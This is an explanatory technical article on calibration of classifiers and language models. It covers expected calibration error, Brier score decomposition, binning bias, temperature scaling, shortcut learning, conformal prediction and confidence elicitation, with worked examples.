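# Calibration Checks on Accurate Models, and How Interpretability Helps Find the Cause of Miscalibration

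## Accuracy, confidence and calibration

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as X-rays into "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Most modern classifiers also attach a probability to the class they choose. Calibration is how closely that probability matches how often the choice is right. Interpretability is the study of which parts of an input or the model produced an answer. Researchers use it to find out why a model's probabilities are wrong.

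A classifier that reads chest X-rays could get 90% of them right but report 99% confidence on every one. At 99% confidence, we would expect 10 mistakes in 1,000 scans, but the classifier would make 100. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) recommends passing control to human doctors when a diagnosis network has low confidence. If a clinic with too few doctors to check every scan sent them only those with confidence below 95%, they would see none of this classifier's scans, and all 100 mistakes would reach patients unreviewed. The clinic couldn't detect this problem from accuracy alone, because accuracy would still be 90% if the classifier had reported low confidence on exactly the 100 scans it got wrong.

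Underconfidence, the opposite error, is less dangerous but still wastes doctors' time. A classifier that is right 99% of the time but reports 80% confidence sends them every scan.

### From raw scores to a confidence score

The last layer of a neural network classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. Logits can be negative or greater than 1, so they are not probabilities. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

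pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k and pₖ its probability. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence score, here 0.67. If every logit doubles, to 4, 2 and 0, the top probability rises to 0.87, but the answer stays the same. Doubling the logits never changes which class has the largest probability, so doing it across a whole test set would change the classifier's confidence but not its accuracy.

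A language model uses the same softmax to give each token in its vocabulary (a word or piece of a word) a probability of coming next. For a multiple-choice question, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) lists the candidate answers after the question, each with a label such as (A) or (B), and takes the most probable candidate as the answer. The confidence is that candidate's probability relative to the others. With a similar format, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that the largest models it tested gave well-calibrated probabilities, provided that the prompt listed the options before the model answered.

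Confidence is harder to measure on open-ended questions because the same answer can be worded in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all give the same answer, so the probability of any one of these strings is not the model's confidence in Paris. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many responses, group them by meaning, and use the largest group's share of the responses as the confidence. A language model can also state its confidence in words or as a number (verbalized confidence), but this need not match its softmax probabilities.

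A number labeled "confidence" is not always a confidence score. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audited a group of models that return probabilities over declared options without generating text. For one prediction, the top probability was 0.896 and the field named "confidence" was 0.632. The field measured how concentrated the probabilities were across the options, not how likely the prediction was to be right, so a clinic that set its review threshold on that field would be using the wrong number.

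### What training rewards

Training adjusts a network to lower a loss. For classifiers, the usual loss is cross-entropy, also known as negative log-likelihood. For each example, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

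The X-ray classifier has two classes, so when it is wrong at 99% confidence, it has given the correct class a probability of only 1%. Its cross-entropy loss on that scan is 4.6, compared with 0.01 on a scan it gets right. It gets nine scans in ten right, so its average loss is about 0.47. With the same answers at 90% confidence, the average would have been about 0.33, the lowest possible for any constant confidence. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the general result that cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected loss reaches its minimum only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

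Nakkiran and colleagues argue that trained models should be calibrated because training should find "easy wins". If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions and gets 60% of them right, lowering its confidence on those questions would lower its loss. Models can still be miscalibrated because this argument applies to the expected loss over the whole population of cases, while training uses a finite sample that a large network can fit almost perfectly. Some language models are also later trained with a different objective.

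### The formal condition

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration compares it with confidence at every level of confidence:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1

A model is perfectly calibrated if, of all the answers it gives with confidence c, a fraction c are right. Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. A model is overconfident where its confidence is above its accuracy, and underconfident where it is below. A model can be overconfident in one confidence range and underconfident in another, which an overall average may hide.

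Three points about this condition cause trouble in practice.

- It describes a set of predictions and never a single one. A forecast of 80% followed by a dry day was not thereby wrong. Since confidence varies continuously, few predictions share exactly the same value, and researchers have to group similar values into bins before they can compare anything. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap over such bins, with 0 as the ideal.
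- It looks only at the class the model chose. Silva Filho and colleagues name this "confidence calibration" and warn that it is much weaker than requiring the whole list of probabilities to be right. A prediction of 70% for one species of iris, 10% for a second and 20% for a third could have a correct 70% and still have the other two the wrong way round.
- It holds relative to a population. A model calibrated on one hospital's patients has no guarantee on another's.

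Calibration also matters for decisions that don't involve human review. Silva Filho and colleagues show that if a false alarm is four times as harmful as a missed case, the best rule is to raise the alarm only when the probability of a real case exceeds 0.8. This threshold follows from the relative harms alone when the probabilities are calibrated; otherwise, somebody has to search for a new threshold each time the harms change.

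### From weather forecasts to neural networks

Calibration checks are older than machine learning. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 in which Cleve Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability and counted how often it rained. It rained for eight of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%. That is 53%, so forecasts in this range were slightly too low.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, addressed a complaint at the U.S. Weather Bureau that scoring schemes tempted forecasters to "play the system" and issue forecasts that differed from what they believed. His score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened, removes the temptation because a forecaster who claims certainty without the skill to justify it will on average score worse.

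Brier also saw that a forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who said 30% on all ten occasions would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. That forecaster would score 0.42, compared with 0.19 for the real forecasts, where lower is better. The constant forecast lacks resolution, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In 1973 Allan Murphy split scores of this type into a calibration part and a sharpness part. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (2018) traces the statistical literature on the subject back to that step.

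Machine learning researchers took up the idea around the turn of the century, when John Platt published a method for turning the scores of an older type of classifier into probabilities. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that this no longer held. On a standard set of images in 100 classes, the average confidence of a small five-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but far too confident. Calibration may not have declined as clearly as these results suggest. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Johansson and Gabrielsson of 25 two-class tasks, in which small networks were often poorly calibrated too.

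### Shortcuts and distribution shift

Accuracy, confidence and calibration don't describe how a model arrives at its answers. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the example of cows in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can do well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach.

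Ordinary testing does not catch this, because developers usually split one collection of data at random into a training set and a test set, and any accidental regularity ends up in both. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Rules based on shape and on position give identical answers on pictures with the original layout, so no score computed on those pictures can show which rule the network learned. Finding out requires a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given.

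In one medical example, a network detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly poorly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's base rate, the share of its patients who had pneumonia.

Suppose 40% of scans at one hospital and 5% at another come from patients with pneumonia, each hospital contributes the same number of scans, and the model uses only the hospital's token to infer the base rate. It always answers "no pneumonia", with 60% confidence at the first hospital and 95% at the second, and it is right 60% and 95% of the time respectively. The model is perfectly calibrated and 77.5% accurate, but it uses no features of the lungs. At a third hospital with the second one's token and the first one's base rate, it would report 95% confidence and be right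 only 60% of the time.

Attribution methods can help find such rules by scoring how much each part of an input, such as a word or a pixel, contributed to a prediction. Some methods delete a part and record how far the probability falls. Integrated gradients moves in small steps from a blank input to the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each part along the way. *The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) applies integrated gradients to text classifiers.

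### Four combinations

Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy and whether it learned the task are thus separate questions, and all four combinations of answers can occur. Three of the cases below come from Delaunay, who tested each model on 300 examples per dataset. One dataset, HANS, tests whether a model can tell if a second sentence follows from a first, and any model that only matches words fails it. For example, "The nurse beside the pilot laughed" contains the words "the pilot laughed" but does not imply that the pilot laughed, because the sentence is about the nurse laughing.

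| | Task learned | Shortcut learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Calibrated** | Tev1-4B on HANS: 93% accuracy, ECE 0.03 (Delaunay) | Five models on AG News, a news-topic dataset: ECE 0.01, with 92–97% of predictions shortcut-cued (Bihani and Rayz) |
| **Miscalibrated** | Nimble-9B on emergency triage: 99.7% accuracy, average confidence about 91% (Delaunay) | Tev1-0.8B on HANS: 66% accuracy, average confidence 88% (Delaunay) |

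The examples don't fully support the column headings. Tev1-4B avoided one family of shortcuts but may use others. A program assembled the triage cases from templates, so near-perfect accuracy on them is not evidence of skill with real patients. On AG News, a prediction counts as shortcut-cued when a highly attributed word is also strongly associated with the predicted label across the dataset. "President" is such a word for world news, and Bihani and Rayz accept that it can be a genuine cue.

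Tev1-0.8B is the most instructive of these models. Its ECE was 0.037 on e-SNLI, an ordinary dataset for the same sentence task, so it would have passed a routine calibration check. On HANS its ECE was 0.213. Delaunay then applied temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one fitted number, and the ECE on HANS fell to 0.042. This doesn't change the model's answers, so it still relied on the shortcut and got a third of the pairs wrong, though with appropriately lower confidence.

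Low calibration error and high accuracy on familiar data are therefore each compatible with either column of the table. The remaining question is which evidence can distinguish the columns.

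## How calibration is measured

ECE values such as those in Delaunay's audit depend on how the researcher groups the predictions, and an ECE can be zero even when the underlying errors are large.

### Building a reliability diagram

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions on test cases with known answers. For 800 of them, its confidence is 0.99 and 760 are correct, an accuracy of 0.95. For the other 200, its confidence is 0.80 and 140 are correct, an accuracy of 0.70. Its overall accuracy is 0.90.

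To draw a reliability diagram for this classifier, a researcher would:

1. Divide the confidence range from 0 to 1 into bins, for example ten of equal width.
2. Calculate the average confidence and the accuracy of the predictions in each bin.
3. Plot one point per bin, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis.
4. Draw the diagonal on which accuracy equals confidence.

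The predictions at 0.99 fall in the top bin. Guo and colleagues assign a value on a boundary to the lower bin, so the predictions at 0.80 fall in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8. The diagram then has two points, (0.99, 0.95) and (0.80, 0.70). Both lie below the diagonal, so the classifier is overconfident at both levels. An underconfident model would have points above the diagonal.

The points in a reliability diagram don't show how many predictions each one represents. Guo and colleagues note this limit and print a histogram of the confidences above their diagrams. The counts matter because a point based on few predictions can be far from the diagonal by chance. With 200 predictions, an accuracy of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a gap of 0.10 is probably real. With ten predictions, the standard error is about 0.14, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

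Bins can have equal width. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes an alternative, bins with equal numbers of predictions. Accurate classifiers tend to produce confidences close to 1, so equal-width bins put most predictions in the top bin and leave the others nearly empty. Equal-count bins avoid this, but a bin in a sparse region may cover a wide range of confidence.

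### Expected and maximum calibration error

ECE reduces the diagram to one number. It takes the vertical distance from each point to the diagonal and weights it by the bin's share of the predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here N is the total number of predictions, nₘ is the number in bin m, and accₘ and confₘ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. In the example, the gap is 0.04 for 80% of the predictions and 0.10 for the other 20%, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.052.

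The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin:

MCE = maxₘ |accₘ − confₘ|

In the example, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. Guo and colleagues suggest this measure for high-risk uses, where the largest gap may matter more than the average. But a single prediction can distort it. If a bin's only prediction is a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.60, its gap is 0.60.

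Neither formula keeps the sign of the gap, so neither distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) therefore also reports average confidence minus accuracy. In the example, this is 0.952 − 0.900 = 0.052, which equals the ECE because the classifier is overconfident in both bins. If the signed figure is closer to zero than the ECE, the model is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

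### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence of prediction i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A right answer at 0.99 adds 0.0001 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9801. Over all 1,000 predictions, the score is 0.0833. (Brier's original version adds up the squared differences for every class, which doubles the score when there are two. His constant 30% rain forecast scores 0.42 on that version and 0.21 on this one.)

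The score mixes calibration with other qualities, but Murphy's decomposition separates them:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × (confₘ − accₘ)². This is the calibration error with squared gaps. Despite its name, lower is better.
- Resolution = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × (accₘ − acc)², where acc is the overall accuracy. It is high when some confidence levels are much more accurate than others.
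- Uncertainty = acc × (1 − acc). It is largest when half of the answers are right.

| Confidence | Predictions | Accuracy | Share of ECE | Share of reliability | Share of resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 800 | 0.95 | 0.032 | 0.0013 | 0.0020 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.020 | 0.0020 | 0.0080 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.052 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |

Uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0900, so the full split is 0.0833 = 0.0033 − 0.0100 + 0.0900. If the classifier had reported 0.95 and 0.70 instead of 0.99 and 0.80, reliability would have been zero and the score would have been 0.0800. Reliability is therefore the part of the score that better calibration alone could remove.

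The split also exposes a model that ECE rates too highly. Suppose a second classifier gives the same answers but always reports a confidence of 0.90, which is its accuracy. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) points out that a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy has an ECE of zero, whatever the number of bins. Like Brier's constant rain forecaster, this classifier has no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.0900, worse than the first classifier's 0.0833. ECE and the Brier score rank the two classifiers in opposite orders, and the Brier score's order is better for choosing which scans to review.

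Brier scores from different test sets are hard to compare because the uncertainty term makes up most of each score. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes this term as a property of the data alone. That is true when the outcome is an event such as rain, which has the same base rate for every forecaster. When the outcome is whether the model's answer was right, the term also changes with the model's accuracy.

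The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is another common measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first classifier's AUC is about 0.72, and the constant classifier's is 0.5, the same as guessing. Martin-Maroto and colleagues show that AUC stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the confidences, so it does not measure calibration.

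High resolution doesn't show that a model learned its task. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) warns that when a model judges whether a text contains the answer to a question, better separation does not prove that the model used the text's meaning. The pneumonia model reads only the hospital's token, yet its reliability term is zero and its resolution is 0.031, about three times that of the classifier in the worked example.

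### Bias from bins and small samples

The worked example has only two confidence values, so any sensible bins give the same ECE. Real models produce a different value for almost every input, so the choice of bins affects the ECE.

Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose half of the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.72 and are correct 78% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.78 and are correct 72% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although the confidence of every prediction in it is off by 0.06. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes this as opposite residuals within a bin. Splitting the bin at 0.75 would reveal the errors.

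Narrow bins can make ECE too high because each bin holds few predictions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions, all with confidences very close to 0.80. If they all fall in one bin, its accuracy will typically differ from 0.80 by about 0.01 through chance. If they are split into 100 bins of ten, the typical difference in each bin is about 0.10. ECE takes absolute values, so these differences do not cancel, and the model gets an ECE of about 0.10 even though its true calibration error is zero.

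*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) describes both the downward bias from binning and the upward bias from a finite sample. It also shows that the upward bias depends on accuracy. If the model in the last paragraph had confidences near 0.95 and were right 95% of the time, its ECE in 100 bins would be about 0.06. It would look better calibrated than the 80% model, though both are perfectly calibrated.

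The number of bins used to compute expected calibration error (ECE) can reverse a study's conclusion. Minderer and colleagues compared image classifiers of one family that differed in size, training length and training data. After temperature scaling, ECE was nearly linear in classification error, but the number of bins determined whether it rose or fell as error increased. A researcher could therefore have used the same predictions to report that more accurate models are better calibrated or that they are worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues used 100 equal-size bins for their main results and checked them against other versions of ECE, the Brier score and the model's likelihood. They also recommend looking at accuracy and calibration together, because changing the bins rarely changed which models were beaten on both by another model.

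In a test on synthetic data, *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) found that ECE changed by up to 0.02 as the number of equal-width bins went from 5 to 50. That change is small next to the test data's ECE of about 0.43, but it would be large for a model with an ECE of 0.03. Sample size can matter as much. Tev1-4B had an ECE of 0.03 on 300 HANS examples. With that many examples, a perfectly calibrated model with the same accuracy and confidences near 0.93 would get an ECE of about 0.01 if the examples all fell in one bin and almost 0.04 if they spread evenly over ten, so Tev1-4B's result is compatible with perfect calibration. Tev1-0.8B's ECE of 0.213 on the same dataset is far too large for chance to explain.

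### Estimators that correct or avoid bins

Debiased estimators subtract the part of the gap expected from chance. Minderer and colleagues show that, for a bin with n predictions, the squared gap is too large on average by the variance of the individual differences between correctness and confidence, divided by n. In the 0.80 group of the worked example, this is 0.21 / 200, or about 0.001, so the squared gap falls from 0.010 to about 0.009. The correction is larger for bins with fewer predictions, but it doesn't recover errors that cancelled out inside a wide bin.

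Isotonic regression forms the groups from the data. It sorts the predictions by confidence, merges neighbouring groups wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises, and repeats this until accuracy never falls. The result is a staircase that gives an accuracy for each confidence. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) uses this staircase as the reliability diagram and calculates the parts of the Brier score from it. Reliability is then the improvement in the score when the staircase's values replace the original confidences. This split is exact for continuous confidences, unlike the one based on bins. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* checked it on 70 combinations of classifier and label, and the three parts added up to the Brier score each time, apart from rounding.

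The staircase is fitted to the same labels used to measure calibration error, so on a small sample it can fit chance patterns and make the error look larger than it is.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid this by splitting the test data. They fit a recalibration function, which replaces each reported confidence with a corrected one, on one part and measure how much it lowers the loss on the other. In the worked example, the best possible correction lowers the Brier score from 0.0833 to 0.0800, a decrease equal to the reliability term. They also construct other losses for which the decrease equals the average absolute gap that ECE is meant to estimate, and they can divide this gap into overconfidence and underconfidence.

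The estimate is on average no higher than the true error, because the fitted recalibration function can do no better than the best possible one. A high V-ECE is therefore good evidence of miscalibration, but a low one may only mean that the function was poor or that there was too little data to fit it. Berta and colleagues built a benchmark from real classifiers and simulated the labels so that the true error was known. Their method was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two-class problems and the most accurate of five for problems with more classes.

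Smooth ECE replaces bins with a moving average. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes Błasiok and Nakkiran's version, which averages the difference between outcome and confidence for each prediction with the differences of its neighbours, giving closer neighbours more weight. The width of the neighbourhood must equal the smooth ECE it produces, and a search finds the value for which this holds, so the researcher has no setting to choose. However, the result is the error after smoothing, and Berta and colleagues note that it gives no one-sided bound on the original calibration error. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) notes that smooth ECE plots leave out sharpness, which made it difficult to compare two recalibration methods that differed mainly in how much resolution they kept.

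No estimator of calibration error is accurate for every possible model. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a proof of this for the squared calibration error. Suppose a model's confidences vary continuously around 0.5, so that no value occurs twice. The true chance of being right could be 0.5 at every value, or it could jump between 0 and 1 from one value to the next in a pattern too fine for the sample to reveal. The data would look the same, but the squared calibration error would be about 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so any estimate must be off by at least about 0.125 in one of them. More data doesn't remove the problem, because the pattern could always be finer.

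Chatterjee and Barber argue that such patterns are rare, since trained classifiers usually have smooth or steadily rising outputs. Their measure, rankECE, sorts the predictions by confidence, multiplies each prediction's error by that of its neighbour, and averages the products. In a calibrated model, neighbouring errors are unrelated, so the products average to zero. Where the model is overconfident, neighbouring errors tend to both be negative, which makes their product positive. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and for smooth error curves the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For jagged curves, rankECE can be close to zero even when the true error is large.

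### Errors that cancel between groups

Better estimators of calibration error cannot detect errors that cancel out between groups of cases with the same confidence. Suppose a model reports 0.80 confidence on every case. Half of the cases come from a group in which it is always right, and half from a group in which it is right 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.80, so it is perfectly calibrated by the formal definition and its true ECE is zero, even though its confidence is off by 0.20 in each group.

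*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) uses the term "grouping loss" for the amount this adds to the score, and separates it from miscalibration. In the example, the Brier score is 0.16. It would have been 0.12 if the model had reported 1.0 for the first group and 0.6 for the second, so the grouping loss is 0.04. Recalibration can't remove it, because its only input is the reported 0.80, which is the same for both groups.

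A researcher who knows the groups can calculate each group's ECE separately. Here both values would be 0.20. Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires a model to be calibrated within every group in a large collection, including overlapping ones such as women, smokers and women who smoke.

Both approaches require someone to choose which groups to examine. Nobody can calculate the ECE for X-rays that contain a metal token unless someone has recorded which ones do. Results for smaller groups also vary more by chance, so comparing many groups will usually show a few large gaps even if the model is well calibrated. Averaging the results over groups can hide miscalibration again. In *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service*, an ECE averaged over classes was lower than the other versions of ECE on badly miscalibrated data.

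### The Calibrated Size Ratio

ECE treats a gap of 0.05 the same at every confidence level, but Martin-Maroto and colleagues argue that it shouldn't. A model that reports 0.55 confidence and is right half the time makes 50 errors per 100 predictions, when its confidence implies 45. A model that reports 0.95 and is right 90% of the time makes ten errors instead of five, twice as many as its confidence implies.

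Their Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR), published in May 2026, measures errors relative to the number that the confidences imply:

CSR = (1/N) × Σ 1 / (1 − pᵢ), summed over the wrong answers only

A perfectly calibrated model has a CSR of 1, and overconfidence raises it. In the worked example, each of the 40 mistakes at 0.99 adds 100 and each of the 60 mistakes at 0.80 adds 5. The total is 4,300, so the CSR is 4.3. A calibrated model would need a dataset 4.3 times as large to produce these mistakes at these confidences.

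The maximum calibration error in the example is the 0.10 gap in the 0.80 group, where the classifier made 60 mistakes and its confidence implied 40. The CSR instead highlights the 0.99 group, where the gap is only 0.04 but the classifier made 40 mistakes and its confidence implied eight. If a clinic reviews only scans with confidence below 0.95, the 40 mistakes at 0.99 will reach patients unreviewed.

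Martin-Maroto and colleagues also derive how much the CSR varies by chance in a calibrated model. In the worked example the standard deviation is 0.28, so the CSR of 4.3 is more than 11 standard deviations above 1. They convert this distance into a risk score between 0 and 1, which is practically 1 in this example.

They tested the ratio on 15 datasets with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. Without recalibration, the CSR was more than one standard deviation above 1 on six datasets. The number of such datasets fell to three with Platt scaling, which multiplies the raw score by one fitted number and adds another, but rose to 11 with isotonic regression. Isotonic regression often lowers ECE, but if the highest scores in the fitting data all belong to correct predictions, it assigns them a probability of exactly 1. A later wrong prediction with a score that high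 then has an enormous effect on the CSR.

The ratio has limits of its own:

- It is undefined if any confidence equals 1, so the researcher has to cap such values just below 1.
- It can be dominated by one case. Among 1,000 predictions, a single mistake at a confidence above 0.999 pushes it over 1.
- Errors can cancel in it too. The two groups at 0.80 with accuracies of 1.0 and 0.6 have a CSR of 1. So does a model that is overconfident on half of its predictions (0.90 confidence, 0.85 accuracy) and underconfident on the other half (0.80 confidence, 0.90 accuracy), though its ECE is 0.075.
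- A constant confidence equal to the accuracy also gives 1. Martin-Maroto and colleagues therefore pair the CSR with an accuracy that weights each prediction by its confidence. In the worked example this is 0.908, slightly above the plain accuracy of 0.900.

The CSR is most useful alongside ECE, as a check on the few confident mistakes that an average over all predictions can hide.

### Temperature scaling as a test

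Temperature scaling is mainly a way to correct confidence, but it also shows what kind of error a model has. With the fitted number written as T, the temperature, the softmax becomes:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Logits of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.88. Dividing them by a temperature of 2 gives 1 and 0, which lowers that probability to 0.73 but leaves the first class as the prediction. Temperatures above 1 lower the confidence, and temperatures below 1 raise it. Guo and colleagues choose the temperature that minimises the cross-entropy loss on labelled data that the model did not train on.

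If the worked example is a two-class task, the best temperature is about 1.57. It lowers the confidence scores from 0.99 to 0.949 and from 0.80 to 0.708, close to the true accuracies of 0.95 and 0.70. The ECE falls from 0.052 to about 0.002, so nearly all of the error was uniform overconfidence. If the 0.80 group had been right 90% of the time, the classifier would have needed a temperature above 1 for the 0.99 group and below 1 for the 0.80 group, and no single temperature could have corrected both.

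Guo and colleagues found that one fitted number was usually enough to calibrate the networks they tested. Fitting one number cut the 110-layer image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, whereas a method with about 10,000 fitted numbers overfitted and raised it to 25.5%. When they fitted a separate number for each class, the numbers came out almost equal, and they concluded that miscalibration in these networks was "intrinsically low dimensional".

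Minderer and colleagues use temperature scaling to compare models. A model's average overconfidence or underconfidence often comes from incidental choices, such as training length, and can hide other differences between models. After they fitted a temperature for each model on 20% of the ImageNet validation images, model families that had overlapped on a plot of ECE against classification error separated clearly. The ECE that remains after scaling therefore provides information about a model that the original ECE doesn't.

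The temperature-scaling test shows how much of the calibration error a single temperature removes on the data used for the test, but not what caused the error. A model may be too confident because it trained for too long or because it relies on a shortcut that fails on new data, and one temperature can correct the average confidence in both cases. Tev1-0.8B on HANS is an example of the shortcut case. In a two-class task, any two cases with equal confidence before temperature scaling also have equal confidence after it, so scaling leaves grouping loss unchanged.

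### Conformal prediction and coverage

Conformal prediction checks a different property, coverage. It returns a set of labels instead of one label with a probability, and coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the right label. The sets are designed to reach a chosen coverage, such as 90%.

The simplest version works in three steps:

1. Take labelled cases that the model did not train on, and record how badly each true label fits the model's output, for example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave it.
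2. Find the threshold below which about 90% of these scores fall.
3. For a new case, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. An X-ray with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gets one label, and an X-ray with 0.6 and 0.4 gets both. Average coverage is at least 90% if the new cases come from the same population as the cases in step 1.

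This guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated or its predictions to be accurate. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, for example, Rafe and Das (2026) predicted how 4,591 US adults in a Pew Research Center survey would rate the expected impact of AI on a five-point scale. Coverage was 90.5% for XGBoost, which used 66 survey answers per person, and 91.0% for a baseline that used only the overall frequency of each answer. XGBoost's prediction sets were smaller, containing 3.24 of the five answers on average, compared with 3.74 for the baseline.

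Overall coverage can also hide shortfalls in subgroups, much as overall ECE can. Rafe and Das divided the respondents into 12 groups by race and education and repeated the analysis with 100 random splits of the data. For XGBoost, average coverage ranged from 86.7% for Black college graduates to 92.3% for people in the "Asian/Other" category with some college education. Within a single split, the gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups averaged 13.5 points. Some groups had only 30 to 50 people in each test set, so chance alone would produce a wide gap between the extremes of the 12 groups. The 5.6-point range between the group averages is therefore a better guide to lasting differences.

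The standard remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. Here it raised the coverage of Black college graduates to 92.5%, but the average gap within a split grew from 13.5 to 14.7 points, and the sets became slightly larger. Rafe and Das attribute the failure partly to thresholds based on as few as 32 people. Moving each group's threshold towards the overall one reduced the gap to 13.3 points, hardly better than no adjustment. As with group-wise ECE, the groups that most need a separate check may have too little data for one.

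### Getting a confidence score from a language model

All of these measures take the confidence scores as given. For a language model, a researcher has to choose where to get the scores, and the same model can look well calibrated with scores from one source and overconfident with scores from another.

| Source | How the researcher gets the number | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
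| Option probabilities | Reads the softmax probability of each answer label | Access to token probabilities | Needs a fixed list of answers |
| Verbalized confidence | Asks the model to state a probability | Text output only | Often a round number, and need not match the softmax |
| Agreement between samples | Asks the same question many times and counts the most common answer | Many runs, and a way to group answers by meaning | A mistake that the model repeats gets high confidence |

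Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question about the capital of Australia. It might give "Canberra" a softmax probability of 0.70, state that it is 95% sure, and choose Canberra in 12 of 20 samples, a rate of 0.60. These are three measures of the model's confidence, and no single one is the true one. Each has its own reliability diagram, so an ECE for a language model means little unless the researcher states which measure they used.

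Option probabilities are the closest equivalent to a classifier's output. They are continuous and need only one run, but many commercial services do not provide them. They also measure the probability of a label such as (A), so the order and format of the options can affect them.

Agreement between samples is a coarse estimate of confidence. With ten samples, the estimate can only be a multiple of 0.1. If the model would choose an answer 80% of the time in the long run, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.13, larger than many of the calibration gaps researchers want to detect. The estimate also depends on the sampling temperature, which divides the logits as in temperature scaling. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied and so lowers the measured confidence without any change to the model.

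Verbalized confidence is the easiest kind of confidence to collect and the kind that users see. Michael and colleagues collected it from 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. For multiple-choice questions, they asked each model for a probability for every option and rescaled the numbers if they did not add up to 1. Across all question sets, the models stated an average confidence of 88% in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time.

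Stated confidences are hard to bin because they cluster. On one question set, about 91% of the confidences from ordinary chat models were round figures, compared with 61% from models trained to reason at length before they answer. Michael and colleagues put answers with a confidence of exactly 1.0 in a separate eleventh bin, so that mistakes made with complete certainty would not be mixed in with answers at 0.92 or 0.95. Computing the CSR would require capping these confidences below 1.0 first.

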